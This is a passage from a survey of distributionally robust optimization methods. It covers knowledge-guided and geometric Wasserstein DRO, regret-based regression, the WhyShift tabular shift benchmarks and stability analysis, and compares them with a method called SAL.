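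Blanchet and colleagues aimed instead to improve prediction from few examples. They trained on samples of 20 to 150 points from six datasets and split the data at random, so the training and test data came from the same source. Their linear method had a lower test loss than logistic regression with a standard penalty on all six datasets, and higher accuracy on four. It needs only one labelled dataset. Neither version of the SAL paper cites the method or compares SAL with it.

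### Taking the cost from prior knowledge

Two more recent methods use knowledge from outside the dataset instead of environments. In *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume someone has already fitted a model with coefficients b to data from a related population, such as a large set of health records. They add a term to the usual squared distance that is proportional to (bᵀ(x − x′))², the squared change in the old model's prediction. The distance stays the same for perturbations that don't change this prediction.

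As the charge goes to infinity, the penalty on a linear model becomes √ρ times the distance from θ to the nearest multiple of b. Increasing the radius therefore shrinks the new model towards a rescaled copy of the old one instead of towards zero, which directly remedies over-pessimism if the old model is good. In the three-predictor example, an old model based only on S would leave predictor A unpenalized, so A would be best at every radius above 0.4. An old model based only on V would leave B unpenalized, and B would be best at every radius.

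Wang and colleagues tested the method only in simulations, mostly with fewer than 100 training examples. It beat ordinary Wasserstein DRO and matched or improved on other ways of transferring knowledge between datasets, by up to two percentage points of accuracy in the smallest classification samples.

Wang, Si and Liu (2026), three of the same researchers, extended the idea in *Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization*, which first appeared in September 2025. They allow several protected directions, each with its own penalty, and use the data to set the penalties. They assume that the relation between inputs and target is stable along the protected directions and shifts mainly along the others. This is close to the distinction between S and V, except that the user supplies the directions rather than the algorithm discovering them.

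They also tested the method on real data, predicting the levels of nine surface proteins in single cells from gene activity. When the directions came from models for the other eight proteins, the method beat ordinary Wasserstein DRO on all nine proteins and every competitor on eight of them. In another test, the directions came from models fitted to separate batches of cells. These batches are environments as SAL defines them, so the method could have been compared with SAL.

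Neither of these papers cites or tests SAL, but the 2025 paper cites a tabular data benchmark by Cui and others as evidence that Wasserstein DRO is too conservative in practice.

### When the shape is everything

In *Distributionally Robust PCA with Data-Adaptive Wasserstein Geometry* (June 2026), Xu, Wood and Yang apply the idea to principal component analysis (PCA), which has no target variable and looks for the few directions that best summarize the data. They prove that when the distance weights all directions equally, robust PCA gives exactly the same answer as ordinary PCA at every radius. Changing the size of the set has no effect in that case, and any benefit has to come from its shape.

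Xu and colleagues propose two ways to set the costs from the data. One assigns a low cost to moving variables that ordinary PCA leaves largely unexplained, which pushes the method to capture them. The other assigns a low cost to moving variables that PCA already captures, which reinforces the original answer. They state that these choices encode different assumptions about future data and that neither is better in general. The method needs only one unlabelled dataset, so SAL, which needs labels, could not serve as a baseline. In their introduction, they credit Blanchet and colleagues with learned costs and do not mention SAL.

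### Changing the objective instead

All these methods keep the worst-case loss and change the set. *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (Nietert and Kuhn, October 2026) instead keeps the ordinary Wasserstein ball and replaces the loss with regret, the amount by which a model's loss exceeds that of the best linear model for the same distribution. Some distributions in the set may be so noisy that every model has a high loss on them. These distributions can dominate the worst-case loss even though no choice of model would help much. Subtracting the best achievable loss removes this effect.

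Nietert and Kuhn prove that when a model predicts many outputs from at least as many inputs, DRO's worst-case regret can exceed the best achievable by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of outputs. Minimizing the worst-case regret directly avoids this factor, and so does penalizing the squared spectral norm of the coefficient matrix, which measures how much the model can stretch an input. In their synthetic experiments, DRO's regret grew with the dimension, while the two alternatives' regret stayed roughly flat. When they gave the methods a radius far larger than the real perturbation, ordinary ERM beat all three.

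For a single output, though, DRO achieves the best possible rate, and every regression in the SAL papers has a single output. The two criticisms of DRO are therefore largely separate. Nietert and Kuhn allow any shift within the ball, including shifts that break the relation between S and Y, and they need only one dataset and a radius. They do not test SAL or discuss it as related work. With one output, their spectral penalty reduces to the ordinary ridge penalty, which treats stable and unstable covariates alike.

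## Later methods that follow the geometry of the data, and tests on real shifts

SAL needs environment labels, which many datasets lack. Cui's group therefore looked for a way to shrink the uncertainty set using only the training points. They assumed, as is common for high-dimensional data, that real examples lie on or near a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. For example, a small image has hundreds of pixels, but most combinations of pixel values look like static, and the images that look like digits form a low-dimensional surface.

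Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Data Geometry*, trace over-pessimism to distances that ignore this surface. Wasserstein DRO moves a point in a straight line, which usually takes it off the surface, so the worst case contains inputs unlike any real data. An f-divergence only reweights the training points, but it ignores how different they are from one another. The worst case can therefore shift weight from the whole dataset to a few isolated points with high losses, which are often mislabeled.

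### Letting probability flow along a graph

Their method, Geometric Wasserstein DRO, connects each training point to its k nearest neighbours and uses the resulting graph to approximate the surface. The distance between two weightings of the data is the least "kinetic energy" needed to turn one into the other by moving probability only along the graph's edges, so moving weight farther across the graph adds more to the distance. Like DRO with an f-divergence, the method reweights training points without creating new ones.

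Nobody has a formula for the worst weighting within a given distance, so Liu and colleagues approximate it with a flow. Every point starts with the same probability. The probability pᵢ of point i then changes at the rate

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ κᵢⱼ [(ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ) + β(log pⱼ − log pᵢ)]

where the sum runs over the neighbours j of point i, ℓ is the loss, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge, and κᵢⱼ is the probability at whichever end of the edge is giving it up. The first term in the brackets moves probability from lower to higher loss. The second, an entropy term with a small β, spreads it out again.

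Suppose three points are connected in a line, A–B–C, with edge weights of 1, no entropy term, a probability of 1/3 each, and losses of 1, 1 and 4. No probability flows between A and B because their losses are equal. The losses at B and C differ by 3, so probability flows from B to C at a rate of 1/3 × 3 = 1. A step of length 0.1 therefore moves 0.1 from B to C, giving probabilities of 0.333, 0.233 and 0.433. All of the increase at C comes from its neighbour B, whereas KL reweighting would have taken equally from A and B, leaving each with about 0.283 for the same increase at C.

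A mislabelled point surrounded by correctly labelled ones is in C's position. It can quickly use up its neighbours' probability, but then gains more only as probability arrives from further away. A region of badly predicted points has more edges along which probability can flow in.

The user chooses how long the flow runs, and this time limit T replaces a radius. If the flow in the example continued with β = 1, the weights would settle at about 0.045, 0.045 and 0.909, which is exactly a KL reweighting. Liu and colleagues prove this limit for a graph that joins every point to every other, but the rate formula implies that it holds for any connected graph. The geometry affects only the path to this limit, so the flow has to stop early for the geometry to influence the final weights.

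This limits the usefulness of their main guarantee, which bounds the gap between the flow's weighting and the true worst case at the same distance by a factor that shrinks exponentially with T. The factor is close to 1 for a short flow, so the bound guarantees very little. It becomes tight only when the flow is long enough that the graph no longer matters.

A graph in several disconnected pieces causes the opposite problem, because probability cannot move between the pieces. A rare group that formed its own piece would keep its original share of the weight no matter how badly the model performed on it.

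### What the flow achieves

In the first simulation, an unstable covariate V is close to the target Y in 95% of the 10,000 training points (r = 1.9) and close to −Y in the other 5% (r = −1.3). In every test group, V is close to −Y, and it gets closer as r falls to −3.0. The table gives root-mean-square errors for linear models. For the last column, Liu and colleagues corrupted the labels of 20 training points.

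| Method | Majority training group | Test, r = −3.0 | Test, r = −3.0, 20 noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.339 | 0.888 | 0.876 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.339 | 0.890 | 0.877 |
| Chi-squared DRO | 0.411 | 0.755 | 0.845 |
| KL-DRO | 0.370 | 0.724 | 0.861 |
| Geometric Wasserstein DRO | 0.493 | 0.496 | 0.550 |

Geometric Wasserstein DRO has nearly the same error everywhere, as a model that ignored V would, and its coefficients are far closer to the true ones than any other method's. The tradeoff is a higher error on the majority group, almost 50% above ERM's. The noisy labels make up only 0.2% of the data, but they remove about nine tenths of KL-DRO's advantage over ERM.

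The result depends on the graph. At r = −3.0 the error is 0.496 with k = 5 and 0.508 with k = 20, but it rises to 0.683 with k = 100, because edges begin to join the two groups directly. Liu and colleagues call 100 an extremely large number, though it links each point to only 1% of the others, and they report no results between 20 and 100. Choosing k would also be hard in practice, because validation on data like the training set would favour k = 100, even though its error is higher at r = −3.0. On the majority group, the error is 0.379 with k = 100 and 0.493 with k = 5.

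A second simulation, with 300-dimensional inputs, tests classification. When the misleading link was completely reversed, the new method scored 0.767, chi-squared DRO 0.644 and ERM 0.153. These scores are hard to reconcile with the printed settings. Each of the five stable covariates has a mean of +1 or −1, depending on the label, and a variance of 1, so adding them up would classify about 99% of points correctly, and ERM should have come close to that. Either the settings contain a misprint or something else lowered every method's score.

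On Colored MNIST, Geometric Wasserstein DRO scored 0.696, a strong result given that the noisy labels again limit a classifier that recognises every digit to about 0.80. Chi-squared DRO came next with 0.420, and ERM scored 0.116. The result can't be compared with SAL's on Colored MNIST, because here the training set has only 5,000 images and the colours are mixed differently. Wasserstein DRO, which appears in both papers, scored much lower here, at 0.335.

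The Ionosphere dataset contains radar returns, which the model must classify as useful or useless. Training and test data have the same distribution, so the experiment tests whether a model does poorly on the harder class, not whether it stays accurate under a shift. ERM classified 0.481 of the harder class correctly, Wasserstein DRO and KL-DRO 0.630, and the new method 0.741, without losing accuracy on the easier class. To three decimals, these scores are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests that the test set contained 27 examples of the harder class. If so, the new method classified three more of them correctly than Wasserstein DRO and KL-DRO did.

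All these experiments use a two-stage training shortcut instead of the alternating loop that the convergence theorem covers. SAL is not among the baselines, although Liu and colleagues cite it and the two groups in the first simulation could have served as its environments. The comparison would have been informative because the methods have different limitations. SAL can push V to values that no training point has, but it requires someone to supply the environments. The graph method needs no group labels, but it would have had no minority points to upweight if the 5% minority had been missing from the training data.

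### Noise as a cause of over-pessimism

The group's next method addresses noisy data like the 20 corrupted labels. In *Geometry-Calibrated DRO*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue, with a theoretical analysis, that a probable root cause of over-pessimism is excessive focus on noisy samples. Under squared error, for example, if a label is wrong by 3, even a perfect model has a loss of 9 at that point. The worst-case distribution keeps putting weight there, and the model can reduce that loss only by fitting the bad label more closely.

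Nietert and Kuhn's regret objective subtracts unavoidable loss. Geometry-Calibrated DRO (GCDRO) instead adds calibration terms, built from the geometry of the data, that reduce the influence of noisy points. It applies only to regression. Like the 2022 method, it approximates the worst case with a gradient flow and bounds the error. Liu and colleagues report that GCDRO outperformed conventional DRO methods.

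They also connect its objective to the Helmholtz free energy, which in physics is a system's energy minus its temperature times its entropy. A system held at a fixed temperature settles where its free energy is lowest. The 2022 method already fits this pattern. Its flow seeks weights that maximize

Σᵢ pᵢℓᵢ − β Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

which is the average loss plus β times the entropy of the weights. If each point's energy is minus its loss and β is the temperature, maximizing this expression is the same as minimizing the free energy. Liu and colleagues show that a risk of the free-energy type can extend to standard DRO methods as well.

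Other researchers have studied a different kind of noise, additive noise such as measurement error. In *Noise Tolerance of Distributionally Robust Learning* (2026), Wasserstein DRO did not make models more robust to this noise when the regression function was not convex or its slope had no upper limit.

### Moving along a learned surface

The graph method uses only existing data points, which limits it when the training set is sparse. Huang and Ding (2025), in *An Effective Manifold-Based Optimization Method for Distributionally Robust Classification*, let the adversary create new images but try to keep them on the surface. To do this, they need to know which small changes to each image will keep it on the surface.

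Huang and Ding obtain these directions from a neural network trained with two opposing aims. Contrastive learning makes the network's internal features similar for two altered copies of the same image and dissimilar for different images, while a penalty discourages the features from responding to any small change in the input. Huang and Ding argue that the network should therefore stay sensitive only to changes that alter what the image shows. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, the five strongest directions accounted for over 95% of the network's total sensitivity.

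The adversary then takes steps towards higher loss, as in ordinary Wasserstein DRO, but keeps only the part of each step that lies along the strongest directions. The method uses the length of the path so far to approximate the distance along the surface. This approximation makes the guarantee loose. Even when the penalty on movement is 17 times the loss's smoothness constant, the penalized worst-case loss may be 5.1 times the best achievable.

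Huang and Ding added random noise to images from four datasets, including a medical one. Their method was more accurate under noise than Wasserstein DRO, KL-DRO and two other baselines. But random noise moves an image in every direction, mostly off the surface, and their uncertainty set excludes such changes by design, so the penalty on the network's sensitivity may explain much of the gain. They describe Liu and colleagues' graph method as related work but do not compare their method with it in these tests.

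*Bootstrap Your Uncertainty* (2025) updates both the transport cost and the uncertainty set while the classifier trains, instead of keeping the geometry fixed. It learns the cost with inverse optimal transport, which starts from a matching between points and infers the costs that would make that matching optimal. The abstract reports significantly better results than existing methods across several kinds of shift, but does not name those methods.

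### Natural shifts in tabular data

Most of the tests so far use shifts that the researchers built themselves. Liu, Wang and colleagues, again including Cui, collected natural ones in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023). Their benchmark, WhyShift, draws on three datasets from the US census, one of traffic accidents and one of taxi rides. For example, a model might learn to predict income in California and then be tested on data from Puerto Rico. The researchers compared 22 methods in seven such settings. They tried 200 configurations of each method per setting and chose the best using data from the source.

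They also asked what kind of shift caused each loss of accuracy. In an X-shift, some inputs become more or less common, but the outcome depends on them as before. In a Y|X-shift, that dependence changes, so the same inputs require a different prediction. To separate the two, they compared how the outcome depends on the inputs in the source and target data, using inputs that occur in both. Y|X-shifts accounted for over half of the loss in 87.2% of the cases where accuracy fell by more than eight points.

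This is a problem for SAL, because if its assumption about S and V holds, the average of Y given all the inputs is the same everywhere, and the only possible Y|X-shift is a change in the noise. Liu and colleagues suspect that Y|X-shifts are common in tabular data because important variables are missing. If so, the recorded inputs may contain no fully stable set S for any algorithm to find.

The DRO methods in the benchmark did well in three of the seven settings and poorly in the other four, and their results varied widely with the configuration. Their accuracy improved notably when Liu and colleagues used target data to choose the configuration. Ensembles of decision trees were competitive in six settings, but they lost about as much accuracy between source and target as other methods, so they probably did better only because they fitted the source better.

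Adding a missing variable reduced the performance drop more than changing the algorithm did. When Liu and colleagues added English proficiency to the income data, the drop from California to Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same variable made no significant difference for South Dakota, so choosing which variable to add requires understanding the particular shift.

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025) is an expanded study covering eight datasets, 172 pairs of distributions and 45 methods, and its results are less favourable to robust methods. They did no better than ordinary ones, and the underlying type of model and the tuning affected performance more than the uncertainty set or its radius did. This is an uncomfortable result for a research programme about the shape of uncertainty sets, and Cui and Liu deserve credit for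 publishing it.

The 2023 benchmark does not directly test the methods Cui and his coauthors developed, because it left out SAL, GCDRO and Geometric Wasserstein DRO. The DRO methods it included were chi-squared DRO, a variant that trains on the worst-predicted fraction of the data, outlier-robust forms of both, and Group DRO. It also used neural networks for DRO but gave several rival methods decision trees, which tend to do better on tabular data.

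Simple training also did well on a benchmark from outside the group. Kolesnikov (2023) built Wild-Tab from three industrial datasets, on problems such as predicting weather and power consumption, and ERM performed well on it compared with ten methods designed for shifted data.

### Perturbing data to test a model

If no training method is reliably robust, it helps to know where a given model is fragile. In *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024) measure a model's stability by the smallest perturbation of the data that raises its loss to a chosen level. The larger that perturbation is, the more stable the model. DRO solves the reverse problem, fixing the size of the perturbation and finding the highest loss.

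The perturbation can both move points and reweight them, with a separate penalty for each. On the income data, a network trained against moved inputs was the most stable when the penalty for moving points was low, and one trained to emphasize high losses was the most stable when the penalty for reweighting was low. Both beat ERM. The stability ranking depends on the penalties because each method did best on the kind of change it was trained for.

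The same calculation can test one input variable at a time by forbidding changes to the rest. In the income models, a variable recording whether a person is American Indian was among the most sensitive. The neural network classified about 82% of people correctly overall but only 72% in the racial group where it did worst. Blanchet and colleagues then retrained it while perturbing only the American Indian variable, and accuracy in the worst group improved more than when they perturbed all the racial variables. In SAL's terms, they gave every other covariate an infinite weight. They chose which covariate to perturb by testing a trained model, so they didn't need several environments.
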